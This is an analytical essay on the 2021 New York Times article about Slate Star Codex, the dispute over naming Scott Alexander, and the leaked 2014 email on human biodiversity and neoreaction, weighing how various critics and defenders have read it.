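# Scott Alexander's 2014 email and the New York Times article on Slate Star Codex

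## The blog, the newspaper article and the order of events

Slate Star Codex was a blog on psychiatry, science, politics and artificial intelligence. Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, wrote it from February 2013 to June 2020 under his first and middle names, Scott Alexander. In January 2021 he started a successor, Astral Codex Ten, on the newsletter platform Substack under his full name. On 13 February 2021 The New York Times published "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", an article by the technology reporter Cade Metz about the blog and the people around it. Many of Alexander's readers called it a smear, mainly because of two sentences linking him to Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. Within days an acquaintance, Topher Brennan, published a 2014 email in which Alexander had written that "human biodiversity", the claim that races differ genetically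 in traits such as intelligence, was probably partly correct. People have argued ever since about whether the email vindicates the article.

### The blog and its readers

Alexander had written 1,557 posts by the time he took the blog down. Many were book reviews or long surveys of scientific research. In one from March 2020, he reviewed the medical evidence on face masks and concluded that they probably helped against Covid-19, contrary to early official advice in the United States.

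Alexander's core readers came from the rationalist community, a group centered on his blog and the website LessWrong whose members try to reason better and correct their own biases. Many of them worry about the risks of advanced AI. Alexander had written for LessWrong before he started his blog, and by 2015 he was publishing posts that urged work on AI safety. The blog also drew people into effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In a 2017 survey of effective altruists, Slate Star Codex was the fourth most common way they had first heard of the movement.

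Alexander never worked in the technology industry. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, he attributed his popularity there to his writing about scientific and technological progress, especially AI. Some of his readers were powerful. When journalists later explained to him why they considered him a public figure, they most often cited the investor Paul Graham.

### Human biodiversity, race science and neoreaction

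The two sides use different names for the claim that human populations differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. Proponents call it "human biodiversity", or HBD. Critics call it "race science", which marks it as a continuation of scientific racism. A forum post introducing *Human biodiversity part 4*, from a series of critical essays by the philosopher David Thorstad, describes HBD as "a modern iteration of so-called race science". Hereditarians hold that genes explain part of the average IQ gap between racial groups, which in American debates usually means the gap between Black and white Americans.

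Researchers broadly agree that average test scores differ between some groups, and that genes account for much of the variation among individuals within a population. It does not follow that genes explain the differences between groups, as hereditarians claim. A trait can be highly heritable within each of two groups while the difference between them comes entirely from their environments, as when a farmer sows the same mixed seed in rich soil and in poor soil. In 1996, after the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, an American Psychological Association task force reviewed the evidence, found no direct support for a genetic explanation of the Black–white gap, and concluded that nobody knew the cause. The prevailing view among geneticists and psychologists is still that the evidence does not support the genetic explanation, though a minority of intelligence researchers defend it.

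Neoreaction, also called the Dark Enlightenment, is an anti-democratic online movement. Its best-known writer is Curtis Yarvin, who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. Neoreactionaries often believe in HBD, but a person can accept HBD's empirical claim and reject neoreactionary politics. In October 2013 Alexander published a very long rebuttal of the movement, *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*. For years, this was what most outsiders knew about his dealings with neoreaction.

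### June 2020

Alexander's statement dates the Times's interest to "early 2020", but the other accounts point to June. One member of the community recalled that Metz had written on 1 June with questions about the rationalists' overlap with Silicon Valley, without mentioning the blog. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, wrote that Metz told him in June about a story on Alexander and the rationalists. Metz and Alexander spoke around the middle of the month. In the post that replaced the blog a week later, Alexander (2020) wrote that the reporter had described "a mostly positive piece" about an interesting gathering place for people in tech that had been ahead of the curve on parts of the pandemic. But Metz had also found out Alexander's surname and planned to print it.

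Alexander told the paper that he would delete the blog unless it promised within about a day to leave his name out. It didn't, and he took everything down. The Washington Free Beacon dates the deletion to Monday evening, 22 June, while other accounts give 23 June. A post made late in the evening in California would explain the difference.

By Alexander's count, 513,000 people read the post. He had asked readers to complain politely to a Times technology editor. Several hundred or several thousand of them wrote to what turned out to be one person's working inbox, and he later apologized for this. Supporters started a petition urging the paper to respect his request. It gathered more than 6,000 signatures in a few days, including those of the psychologist Steven Pinker and the philosopher Peter Singer, and eventually reached 7,500.

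On 9 July The New Yorker published Gideon Lewis-Kraus's long article on the quarrel, *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media* (2020). The economist David Friedman, a regular commenter on the blog, found it perceptive and "reasonably fair". Friedman's *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy* summarises it as mostly criticising the overreaction of some people in Silicon Valley, which Lewis-Kraus treated as part of a wider conflict between the technology industry and the press. Lewis-Kraus covered Alexander at length in a national magazine without giving his surname, which weakens any suggestion that the story needed it. Metz has said that he did not think the New Yorker article was fair to his point of view.

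A smaller disagreement concerns when Metz began to look for critics. In *Still Alive*, his return post of January 2021, Alexander wrote that the early interviews had been friendly and that the paper switched to "everyone who hated me" only after the deletion. RationalWiki's *Scott Alexander*, an entry hostile to its subject, cites a tweet from the day of the deletion in which Melissa McEwen wrote that she had already recommended experts on neoreaction to the reporter and found the timing interesting. Both accounts can be true, since recommending experts doesn't mean they were interviewed, and nothing in the tweet shows that Alexander knew of the recommendation.

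### Should the Times have printed the surname?

The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* counts half a dozen questions in dispute at once, including whether the newspaper should have published Alexander's surname. That question is best kept separate from the others, because a newspaper can be wrong to name a man but right in what it says about him, or the reverse.

Alexander gave two reasons for not wanting his real name published. The first was that psychiatrists learn to keep their private lives out of the consulting room so that patients can project their own conflicts onto them, and patients can't do this if they can read their doctor's daily opinions. The second was that he had received death threats and feared that someone might make a false report to send armed police to his house. A bad experience was behind both concerns. In the early 2010s he had blogged under his real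 name, and an interviewer for a psychiatry post had found the blog and questioned his professionalism. He failed to get a training place that year, deleted the blog and started again under a pseudonym.

In *Still Alive*, Alexander conceded that the threats against him were of the ordinary internet kind and that anonymity let him "feel safe and comfortable" but "probably wasn't literally necessary to keep me alive". His main argument was that the Times should have had to justify naming him. As he saw it, the paper instead assumed it had the right to name him and asked him to earn an exemption.

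Metz gave his side in March 2024 in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, by a blogger who writes as ZMD. He argued that Alexander was worth writing about because he was influential, and that a newspaper withholds facts about its subjects only for a very good reason, such as real danger or a war zone. Alexander rejected this premise. Metz said the paper had held "countless discussions" about it. He considered the ethics of psychiatry Alexander's concern ("that's his issue, not mine"), since Alexander had chosen to be a popular blogger. He also said Alexander's full name was no secret, because he had found it in less than five minutes.

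Metz's five-minute search is weaker evidence than it sounds. He started from the blog and looked for the name, while Alexander worried that patients who knew his name would find the blog. Alexander had left old material under his real name online so that a casual search would turn that up first, and an article in the Times would have immediately defeated this precaution. One commenter under the interview made roughly this point. Another replied that patients may have a legitimate interest in knowing what their psychiatrist publishes, which is a fair objection, though Metz did not rely on it.

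It was also unclear whether the paper had a fixed rule. Four Times journalists wrote to Alexander to explain its standards, and by his account each explanation was different. He also pointed out that the Times had let a podcast host appear under the pseudonym "Virgil Texas". The Desk (2020), a site covering the media business, quoted Philip Corbett, the Times's standards editor, who had written that no guidelines could cover every situation and that editors try to balance fairness and privacy against their main goal, "to tell readers what we know". By that description, the decision was a matter of judgment. Metz's position has to be that the paper considered Alexander's reasons and found them insufficient. That view is ungenerous but defensible, given what Alexander himself conceded.

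Alexander left his job so that his employer would not suffer because of the dispute, took some steps to protect himself, and began Astral Codex Ten under his full name on 21 January 2021. He believed by then that the Times had dropped the story, and wrote that it had done "the right thing". The article appeared just over three weeks later and printed his surname, which he had already made public.

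### What Metz argued

Metz presented Slate Star Codex as "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche". The reasoning was that technology companies and the people who run them make decisions that affect millions, including decisions about what people may say online, and that many of those people read the blog. The blog and its forums prized free speech so highly that they tolerated extreme views, so on this view Times readers had good reason to care what went on there.

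Metz cited Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who called the blog essential reading among "the people inventing the future". He also cited Friedman, who praised it as the one place he knew online for civil conversation across a wide range of views, with commenters running from communists to anarcho-capitalists. Metz added that the voices "also included white supremacists and neo-fascists", and reported Friedman's remark that only "social justice warriors" struggled to be heard. He noted that Alexander linked to the blog of Nick Land, a British philosopher whose writings on race have been taken up by white nationalists. He also cited Alexander's harsher lines about feminists, and a Reddit user who saw similarities between one of Alexander's posts and the memo on women in technology for which Google fired the engineer James Damore.

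Metz also tied the community around the blog to Yarvin, to the investor Peter Thiel and to Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and outspoken critic of the press. The most striking item was an email Srinivasan sent to Yarvin after the news site TechCrunch had published an article on links between neoreactionaries, rationalists and Silicon Valley. Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) reproduced a passage in which Srinivasan suggested that it might be interesting to "sic the Dark Enlightenment audience on a single vulnerable hostile reporter". The email is serious evidence about Srinivasan, but Alexander neither sent nor received it, so it is no evidence about him. Alexander has said that he met Thiel once, at a party, and that they spoke for about two sentences. He has also said that Srinivasan emailed him in 2020 with ideas for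 dealing with journalists, which he joked about and did not use.

Aaronson thought the article's thesis was that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. Metz had discussed that idea with Kelsey Piper, a journalist from the rationalist community. He wrote in the article that Piper felt "discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair", and that she wanted him to prove statistically which side was right. Piper gave ZMD a different account. She recalled saying that she disliked journalism that only sets one opinion beside its opposite, and that a reporter's duty was to find out what was true. She suggested that he could check whether the blog led people into right-wing extremism by looking at its annual reader survey or at traffic to right-wing sites. Metz's version omits this suggestion, but he stands by his paraphrase and says that he checked everything with her before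 publication.

Critics also disputed the claim about influence. In *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists*, the economics writer Noah Smith pointed out that technology companies had backed the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Donald Trump from their platforms, so if a blog had been feeding their leaders right-wing ideas for years, the effect had "yet to show up in the data". The libertarian magazine Reason called the idea that a psychiatrist's blog embodied the psyche of Silicon Valley unproven. The technology newsletter Newcomer sided with Metz in *Weekend reading*, arguing that the most powerful investors rarely set out their philosophy in public, so people look for it in what those investors read. That explains why a reporter would start with the blog, but it does not answer Smith, because knowing what a few investors read is not enough to know what they believe, let alone what an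 industry does.

### The week after

Alexander's reply, *Statement on New York Times Article*, was online by 14 February, the day after the article appeared. He rejected the article's main charges and accused the paper of retaliating against him for the protest of the previous summer.

Brennan then posted screenshots of the 2014 email on Twitter. According to *The Scott Alexander Email*, a hostile line-by-line commentary by segyges, Brennan did so because he thought Alexander was not being honest about his relationship to neoreaction. The email's header is dated Thursday 20 February 2014. The date of Brennan's posts is less certain because he later deleted them. RationalWiki puts them about a week after the article, but its notes list a repost by the blogger Emil Kirkegaard, dated and archived on 17 February 2021, so the email was public at most four days after the article. Brennan told Newcomer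 that the screenshots were "100% real". Alexander declined to comment when Newcomer asked whether he contested the email.

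## What the 2014 email says and how it has been read

Brennan had publicly criticised the rationalist community for its dealings with neoreactionaries, and Alexander wanted to defend the time he spent on them. *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024), a blog post hostile to Alexander, reproduces Brennan's account of how the email came about. In that account, Alexander agreed that the people Brennan had in mind had little of value to say, but offered to show him better examples of neoreactionary thought. This is consistent with the opening of the email, where Alexander recalled promising to collect "importantly correct neoreactionary stuff", said he would have liked longer to do it, and offered "the strongest argument I can at this point".

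So he was arguing one side, and could be expected to leave out most of what he thought the movement got wrong. He had already covered that publicly in the Anti-Reactionary FAQ, published four months earlier, which he mentioned to Brennan as "my FAQ" without explaining what it was. Much of it answered Michael Anissimov, a neoreactionary who held that society had been getting worse. Even in the FAQ, Alexander wrote near the end that "some Reactionaries are saying things about society that need to be said" and that a few had good policy proposals, but that their talk of feudalism and absolute monarchy "just discredits them entirely".

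### The eight points

Alexander's first point was that HBD is "probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct". The first half means it is more likely than not that some of HBD is true. The second half is the much weaker claim that nobody can prove HBD false, which is also the case for many false ideas.

He did not define HBD, but he linked to two pages about it, and segyges followed the links. One led to a long 2012 post on Occidental Ascent, a blog almost entirely about the relative intelligence of Black and white Americans. Its author argued that intelligence is highly heritable within populations, so the default assumption should be that the gap between the two groups is highly heritable too. The same inference fails when a farmer sows the same seed in rich and poor soil, because the soil causes the difference between the two crops. The other link led to a post by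 Steve Sailer, a blogger who has long written about race and IQ, reporting a survey of psychologists who specialise in mental testing. Most of the post was about how highly they rated his blog, but the survey also covered the causes of the Black–white gap in IQ.

From these links segyges concludes that Alexander thought Black Americans "probably genetically stupid", and that no other reading is plausible. The links do show that Alexander was writing about race and IQ, so a defender cannot say that HBD means something milder here. But the insulting wording is segyges's own. The hereditarian claim is about averages, and Alexander judged it probably true in part.

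He added that some "less-well-supported HBD-type hypotheses" deserved more investigation. His examples were a blogger's speculation about inbreeding and altruism, and the Wikipedia article on *Albion's Seed*. The book is a history of British migration to colonial America and, as segyges points out, is mostly not about genetics.

Then, in brackets, he asked Brennan to "NEVER TELL ANYONE I SAID THIS, not even in confidence". If Brennan did, Alexander wrote, he would probably "either leave the Internet forever or seek some sort of horrible revenge". Segyges treats this as a threat but allows that it may have been a joke. The wording is comic exaggeration, but Alexander seems to have been serious about wanting secrecy. The request comes straight after the remarks on HBD and before the second point, so it most likely refers to those remarks. It is good evidence that Alexander was deliberately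 keeping his opinion on race and IQ out of public view.

The second point was that the public response to "this" is "abysmally horrible". Alexander cited a comment by the LessWrong user Konk about an article in the *Harvard Crimson*, a student newspaper. The article proposed replacing academic freedom with "academic justice", under which universities would stop research that promoted or justified oppression. Konk, who thought universities already worked this way, trusted their conclusions less when these matched the universities' political biases. Segyges turns this into a belief that any academic research supporting left-wing conclusions on race or sex is "likely false". But Konk wrote only of trusting such conclusions less, and a person can do that while still thinking most of the research is sound.

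Alexander told Brennan that he had downvoted the comment "because I don't want it on LW", although he thought it was "nevertheless correct and important". He also linked to a long post on a neoreactionary blog listing cases in which, according to its author, universities had persecuted conservatives.

In his third point Alexander wrote that hardly anyone except reactionaries discussed "the object-level problem", and that nobody else discussed "the meta-level problem". The simplest reading is that these refer to his first two points, so the object-level problem is whether HBD is true and the meta-level problem is how people react to anyone who raises it. Segyges takes them to include immigration as well, because of the two links. One is dead, but seems to have led to a copy of a column in which the British conservative Peter Hitchens recalled favouring mass immigration as a young Marxist because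 he disliked Britain. The other led to a review of *Exodus*, a book on migration by the economist Paul Collier. Alexander was clearly thinking about immigration, but he took no position on it in the email. He also warned that he was bound to confuse "reactionary insights with insights I learned about through Reactionaries". Segyges infers from this that most of his reading was reactionary. A likelier explanation is that he had come across people on reactionary blogs, such as Collier, who were not reactionaries themselves.

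Alexander's fourth point was about why this mattered. He suspected that "race issues" had helped discredit IQ tests, that employers then relied on college degrees instead, and that the result was mass college attendance, debt, poverty and less social mobility. Segyges reads this as an attack on *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 Supreme Court decision against job requirements that shut out Black applicants without measuring ability to do the work. People who make this argument often blame *Griggs*, so the reading is reasonable, but Alexander did not mention the case. He also agreed with reactionaries that accusations of racism and sexism were "a very strong club" for beating groups outside the mainstream, among them libertarians, atheists, rationalists and Silicon Valley's technology culture.

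The fifth point was a list of "scattered other things" that reactionaries had right:

- Corporal punishment was better than the current system of punishment. Alexander referred Brennan to a section of a post from March 2013 in which he had set out reactionary philosophy at length. That section also covered a reactionary argument about dropping a nuclear bomb on Hanoi, and segyges wonders whether he meant to endorse that too. The fuller text in *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* names only corporal punishment.
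- They understood some historical events better than anyone else. His example was a review of a Churchill biography whose author asked why Churchill had not sought terms with Hitler while Britain fought alone.
- Moldbug had a theory of "why modern poetry is so atrocious", which Alexander said he would not bore Brennan by asking him to read.
- "Michael", probably Anissimov, had alerted him to a tenfold rise in crime over a century, which seemed "REALLY IMPORTANT".

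Segyges goes far beyond the evidence on poetry. In the passage segyges quotes, Moldbug blames bad poetry on the expansion of higher education in the 1960s and 1970s, which he says filled universities with people who had no reason to be there. The passage does not mention race. Segyges notes that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 opened universities to many more Black students in the same period, and offers as "one obvious explanation" that Alexander thinks poetry is bad because Black people can attend universities. The only support for this is the coincidence of dates and the subject of the email's earlier points. Segyges admits that the passage is "technically" ambiguous, but later uses the same guess as a sign of what Alexander wanted to spread.

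The objection about crime is much better. Alexander had argued against Anissimov about crime in the FAQ, which segyges checked in a copy archived six days after the email. He had written that the homicide rate had stayed fairly constant, which suggested that much of the apparent rise in crime came from people reporting more crimes. Yet in the email he presented the rise as a fact and a discovery. Segyges thinks that Alexander had either forgotten his rebuttal or was lying. Forgetting seems more likely, since Brennan could have looked up the FAQ in a minute, but forgetting reflects badly on Alexander's claim in the next point that he could sort good material from bad.

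That sixth point contains the email's most quoted line. Alexander compared neoreactionaries with RationalWiki, a website devoted to debunking pseudoscience. He thought RationalWiki was seldom badly wrong but had little to teach anyone who already knew that homeopathy doesn't work. Neoreactionaries, he wrote, produced "a vast stream of garbage with occasional nuggets of absolute gold in them". He said of the garbage, "I can tune it out", and wrote that he was always learning something important from neoreactionaries. His examples were "the crime stuff", the history of the Second World War and "the HBD".

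Both sides use this line. A commenter under a LessWrong link to Thorstad's essay complains that Thorstad lists everything bad about neoreactionaries as though Alexander had endorsed all of it, when Alexander had called most of it garbage. Jeff Eaton, who comments on the far right, in effect replies that the word "garbage" "doesn't carry a lot of weight" in the context of the whole email. The commenter is right about neoreaction as a whole, but the line doesn't help Alexander on race and IQ, because he named HBD as part of the gold.

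In the seventh point Alexander explained why he criticised neoreactionaries when he was learning so much from them. He called his first reason "purely selfish": posts on neoreaction or gender brought about five times as many hits and new followers as anything else. He also wanted to improve the movement. If neoreactionaries kept their intellectual standards and their "correct criticisms of class and of social justice", but dropped monarchy, feudalism, traditional gender roles and "the Cathedral", they would be "really useful people to have around". "The Cathedral" is Yarvin's name for the universities and press acting as an unofficial ruling power. Critics most often quote Alexander's next reason: "I want to spread the good parts of Reactionary thought." He wrote that becoming a Reactionary would be "stupid" and would also make it harder for him to reach readers outside the movement. Criticising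 the stupid parts while showing appreciation for the good ones seemed to him "the optimal way to inform people of them". He thought his FAQ might have inspired some of the recent press interest in the movement, though he could not prove it. Finally, he liked the company of neoreactionaries, many of whom he found unusual and very smart, and he was glad to have some of them, "not Jim!", as commenters.

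Last, Alexander warned against dismissing ideas because they sound absurd. He thought Brennan had little right to dismiss clever people for saying strange things, since Brennan was interested in cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Alexander also recommended reading Michael Behe, an advocate of intelligent design, because working out why Behe is wrong shows readers how little they know about evolution. He added that arguing with neoreactionaries had forced him to "up my game", even if nothing they said had any value.

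### Authenticity

Brennan vouched for the screenshots, and Alexander would not comment on them. The details in the email fit its date. Konk's comment was in LessWrong's open thread for 18–24 February 2014, and the post about universities had appeared on 2 February. A forger in 2021 could have looked these details up, but it would have taken some effort.

Before publishing his essay on Alexander in October 2024, Thorstad asked publicly whether anyone knew of a credible denial, found none, and wrote to Alexander, who declined to comment. Thorstad still presented the email as alleged and told readers to use their own judgment. The only contrary report comes from Kiera Havens, another critic, who wrote that Alexander had posted "a categorical denial" on raikoth.net, one of his other websites. She does not quote the denial in that passage. Thorstad noted that Alexander had disowned some of the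 worst comments attributed to him, so Havens may have had a different denial in mind.

The email is very probably genuine, and most people on both sides of the argument treat it as such. Alexander's silence on the question proves little by itself, but he could easily have denied a forgery. He also knew how people interpret silence, since he said he had written his statement on the Times article "to avoid silence being taken as evidence of guilt".

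Alexander does not seem to have explained or disowned the email since. He came closest later in the week of the statement, when he wrote on his new blog that he had "vacillated back and forth" on whether genes contribute to racial gaps in IQ, and that he was far surer of the moral equality of all people. This is less committed than the email's "probably partially correct", but the post cannot count as a retraction because he did not mention the email.

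### Brennan's decision to publish

Brennan said he was posting "receipts" to show that Alexander "isn't being honest about his history with the far-right". Alexander had accused Metz of dishonesty, and his supporters were using the accusation against Metz and the paper. According to Brennan, Metz had never written that Alexander endorsed the far right. Readers might infer that Alexander had more sympathy for it than he admitted, and Brennan thought they would be correct. Brennan also denied having broken a confidence, describing Alexander as "a vague internet acquaintance at the time" who had never asked if he could speak in confidence.

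Those who object to the publication say that a private message is private even if the recipient promised nothing, and that outsiders lack the context of the exchange. Some critics of Alexander are uneasy too. *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* reprints the email with "a certain hesitation", on the grounds that it was already circulating widely and was too illuminating to ignore. Segyges defends publication without such doubts, arguing that people do not owe secrecy to someone who demands it unasked, and that the public also learned about American surveillance programmes and the planning of the Vietnam War from documents somebody wanted hidden. Segyges would make an exception for leaks that reveal only common embarrassments, such as an affair, but not for evidence that someone is lying.

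Brennan did not break a promise, since Alexander asked for secrecy in the same message as the disclosure and Brennan had no chance to refuse. But most people expect correspondents not to publish their letters even without a promise, and Alexander had made his request in capital letters. The comparison with state secrets is weak because a government must account to the public for what it does, and a blogger has no such duty to reveal every private opinion. The only remaining justification for the publication is the charge of dishonesty.

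The charge is partly right. In his statement, Alexander told readers that he had written a 30,000-word condemnation of one of the right-wing figures in the article, and that the two had since exchanged emails about how fair it was. He did not add that he had learned things from neoreactionaries that he considered important, enjoyed their company and hoped to improve their movement. Anyone who knew only the statement would have thought he was more clearly opposed to them than he had been in 2014. Reasonable people disagree about whether this omission was serious enough to justify publishing a private email.

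### A covert plan or a private judgment

Segyges draws the harshest conclusion, that Alexander "demonstrably lies about what he believes in public" and argues against ideas in order to promote them. Thorstad draws six implications from the email, and the LessWrong commenter accuses him of inferring "the worst possible intent" with little justification. But Thorstad also credits the FAQ as one of the best-known criticisms of the movement's excesses. He thinks a person can push back against some bad ideas while holding others, and nothing in the email contradicts that.

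The theory that Alexander argued against what he believed conflicts with his own words. He told Brennan, in a message he expected nobody else to read, that becoming a Reactionary would be stupid. Segyges restates this as a wish not to be *known* as a Reactionary, which is a different thing. Alexander did count the attention his FAQ had brought to neoreactionaries as a benefit, and segyges is right to find that striking. It does not follow that he wrote the FAQ for that purpose, or that he secretly agreed with the people he was refuting. He hid his opinion about race and IQ, but he had said openly in the FAQ that some neoreactionaries had worthwhile things to say.

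Eaton's reading is less conspiratorial: Alexander believed neoreactionaries were tackling critical questions that few others would touch, accepted their information too readily, and avoided public association with them partly to keep his credibility with everyone else. The blogger who quotes Eaton is milder still, and cannot imagine that Alexander wrote his essays against neoreaction as a smokescreen. This blogger thinks Alexander's liberalism is sincere and his failing is overconfidence: "No, he cannot tune out the garbage." Alexander's handling of crime supports this view, because he accepted from a neoreactionary a claim he had explained away in public.

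It is unclear whether HBD was among the "good parts" that Alexander wanted to spread. He had listed it among the important things he had learned, which suggests that it was, and he could have promoted the idea without admitting that he held it. But when he described the movement he would like to see, he named its criticisms of class and social justice "and few other things", without mentioning HBD. He had also just told Brennan that he had voted down a comment he agreed with to keep it off LessWrong, which is odd behaviour for someone trying to spread such views there. The email shows that Alexander held a hereditarian opinion, with some hedging, and hid it. It is reasonable to suspect that he also planned to win others over to it, but he did not write that.

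## Whether the article treated Alexander fairly

When the Times article came out, its readers had not seen the email. Most of what they learned about Alexander's views on race and intelligence came from two consecutive sentences. Metz (2021) wrote in *Silicon Valley’s Safe Space* that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray" in one post, and identified Murray as the man who "proposed a link between race and I.Q." in *The Bell Curve*. He added that in another post Alexander had "pointed out" Murray's belief that Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people".

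Both sentences are accurate. Alexander sided with Murray in one post and described Murray's opinion of Black people in another. But most people who read the sentences together will conclude that he sided with Murray about race.

### The 2016 post on poverty

Alexander aligned himself with Murray in a May 2016 post titled "Three Great Articles On Poverty, and Why I Disagree With All Of Them". He divided attitudes to poverty into four quadrants and wrote that Murray was the only public figure he could think of who shared his. Both men doubted "that the 55 year old Kentucky trucker can be taught to code", and Alexander suspected that Murray had no great hopes for the trucker's children either. Murray's solution was a basic income, a regular payment that people receive whether or not they work, and Alexander wrote, "I guess that's mine too".

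Alexander did not mention race in that paragraph, but he wrote that neither he nor Murray "would dare reduce all class differences to heredity", which suggests he thought heredity explained some of them. This makes the post a little closer to *The Bell Curve* than he later acknowledged when he called the point of agreement "unrelated". The book's subtitle is *Intelligence and Class Structure in American Life*, and its chapters on poverty, crime and unemployment use data on white Americans only. Still, someone can believe that genes affect who ends up poor without believing that they explain the gap between Black and white Americans.

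A commenter under ZMD's interview with Metz also noticed the reference to heredity. The commenter thought race was an obvious implication for anyone who treats it as a stand-in for genetics, though the commenter does not. The commenter argued that Metz could have quoted the paragraph and many Times readers would still have thought badly of Alexander. Quoting it would have been fairer, because readers could have judged the connection for themselves.

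Alexander's other public praise of Murray also concerned welfare. Around the time of Donald Trump's inauguration, someone asked him what he would do if he woke up as the new president. He gave a half-joking list of appointments that included Murray as "Welfare Czar" and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders as secretary of labor.

### Alexander's statement

In his reply, Alexander reprinted the paragraph about the trucker and called the Times's implication "a weirdly brazen type of falsehood for a major newspaper". He was more careful further down, where he did not want to accuse the paper of lying "exactly" and compared its method to a well-known joke summary of *The Wizard of Oz*, in which a girl arrives in a strange country, kills someone and joins three strangers to kill again. The comparison describes the Murray passage better than "falsehood" does, since everything in the summary happens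 in the film.

Metz had also written that Alexander described some feminists as "something close to Voldemort", the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander replied that in 2014 he had made the comparison about a specific group, whom he accused of bullying people until they were traumatised and suicidal. By 2017 he had crossed the line out and asked readers to stop taking it out of context. "Some feminists" fairly described that group. But Metz, who came to the blog years later, very probably saw the line crossed out, and his readers would have wanted to know that.

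Alexander denied being a bad ally to women in technology. He thinks the industry has few women mainly because girls lose interest in computing by high school, where computer science classes are already about 80% male, and not because companies openly discriminate. He also wrote that there was no evidence that women are inherently less intelligent or worse at maths.

The article contains an error about James Damore's Google memo. Metz wrote that the memo attributed the low number of women in technical jobs to "biological differences, not anything else". Robby Soave, in Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, pointed out that Damore had used phrases such as "may in part explain". The error also hurt Alexander, because Metz went on to report a reader's view that the memo resembled writing on the blog.

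Alexander accepted that he was a few degrees of separation from right-wing figures such as Thiel, but thought most people were about as close to some Trump supporter. He described himself as a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden. That reasonably answers anyone who thought he supported Trump, but it doesn't show what he believed about race and IQ.

### Soave, Yglesias and Aaronson

Soave called it "extremely misleading" to suggest that Alexander was aligned with Murray on race and IQ. His criticism is right about the 2016 post, but the email makes it hard to defend as a claim about what Alexander believed.

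Matthew Yglesias, a journalist who enjoyed the blog but did not share its outlook, called the article "terrible" in *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics* (2021). He agreed that the alignment with Murray was about a basic income. He found Metz's choice of evidence odd because "it's not difficult to find Alexander expressing genuinely controversial views about race". Yglesias's example was a post about giving to charity, in which Alexander imagined that the Black Lives Matter campaign on Twitter, with five million participants, had stopped the police from ever again harming an unarmed Black person. Alexander estimated that this would save 2,000 lives over twenty years, or one for every 2,500 participants, and that each participant could have done as much good by giving a dollar to a malaria charity. Many readers would find this offensive, but Alexander was comparing ways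 of saving lives, and his argument did not involve genes. The post would have been good evidence for a different charge, that he was dismissive of anti-racist activism.

Aaronson thought the article contained no false statements, which was slightly too generous given the error about Damore. But he objected that it "constantly insinuates nefarious beliefs and motives" through its choice of words and omissions. The sentence about Murray might have been "fair enough", he wrote, if Metz had added that Alexander was endorsing "hereditarian leftism" and a basic income. He made a similar complaint about the mention of Nick Land, whose blog Alexander had linked to when Land was known mainly for strange writings on AI and philosophy.

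Aaronson had spent many hours helping Metz with the story. He listed 14 objections to the article and wrote that he had told Metz about every point he now found missing. If his account is accurate, Metz knew what the 2016 post was about, and Metz or his editors left it out. That would be more damaging to the article than anything in Alexander's statement.

### Was it retaliation?

Alexander based his charge of retaliation partly on warnings from people "in the know", who had told him the paper would publish something as negative as possible once it had an excuse. He suspected that the paper had pressured Metz into writing the article, and asked his readers not to cause Metz any trouble.

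Even some of the article's harshest critics rejected this theory. Yglesias thought Alexander's view was too conspiratorial. Tanner Greer, writing at The Scholar's Stage, accused Metz and his editors of "journalistic malpractice—or something very close to it", but called the talk of hit jobs "silly and conspiratorial". He quoted the journalist Elizabeth Spiers, who wrote that people at the Times "are not thinking about Scott or the site at all".

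Greer's own explanation was framing. A reporter has to simplify a subject twice, first when deciding what to investigate and again when cutting the findings to article length. A busy reporter who starts with the wrong idea of a community can therefore misdescribe it without malice. Greer thought the Times made this worse, and cited a former editor there who remembered reporters looking for stories to fit a "narrative" their editors had already chosen.

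The timing and some anonymous warnings are thin support for a charge that the Times took deliberate revenge on Alexander. His best evidence is that Metz's interviews turned hostile after Alexander deleted the blog, but any reporter would get curious about a man who suddenly takes down seven years of writing. The Times may still have had mixed motives, and Alexander's supporters have fair questions about how the story changed. In *On standing up sans backbone*, Aaronson asked how the original hook, the rationalists' early warnings about Covid-19, had vanished from the article. He wanted to understand that and the editors' role before talking to Metz again.

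### The review of *The Cult of Smart*

In his statement, Alexander had shown that the 2016 post was not about race, but he had not said what he thought about race and IQ. Some readers told him the omission was cowardly. He said these complaints were why he returned to the subject later that week, in a review of *The Cult of Smart*, a book by the socialist writer Freddie deBoer.

DeBoer argues that differences in intelligence between individuals are mostly genetic and that this does not affect anyone's worth. He also insists that the gaps between racial groups are environmental, and condemns people who suspect otherwise. Alexander thought this undercut the book's argument. He reasoned that if a person's genes do not affect their moral worth, the same is true of groups, so the case for racial equality would be just as strong if the gaps were entirely genetic.

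Alexander wrote that he had never read *The Bell Curve*, but had read papers and articles that he assumed made the same case. He would normally have deferred to experts on a subject so far from his own field, but the surveys of expert opinion had alarmed him. In a 1987 survey, about three times as many experts attributed the gap to both genes and environment as to environment alone. In another, whose latest version was from 2020, the ratio was about four to one. He asked readers to write to him if they could show that the samples were biased or that he was misreading the results.

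Alexander's own probability estimate was "I am still freaking out about this, go away". He said he distrusted his judgment because he was a white person in a country with a long history of white supremacy, and because everyone would hate him if he leaned towards the genetic explanation. He wrote that the best he could do was to "route around this issue" when thinking about important questions. He also threatened to ban anyone who argued about race and IQ in the comments.

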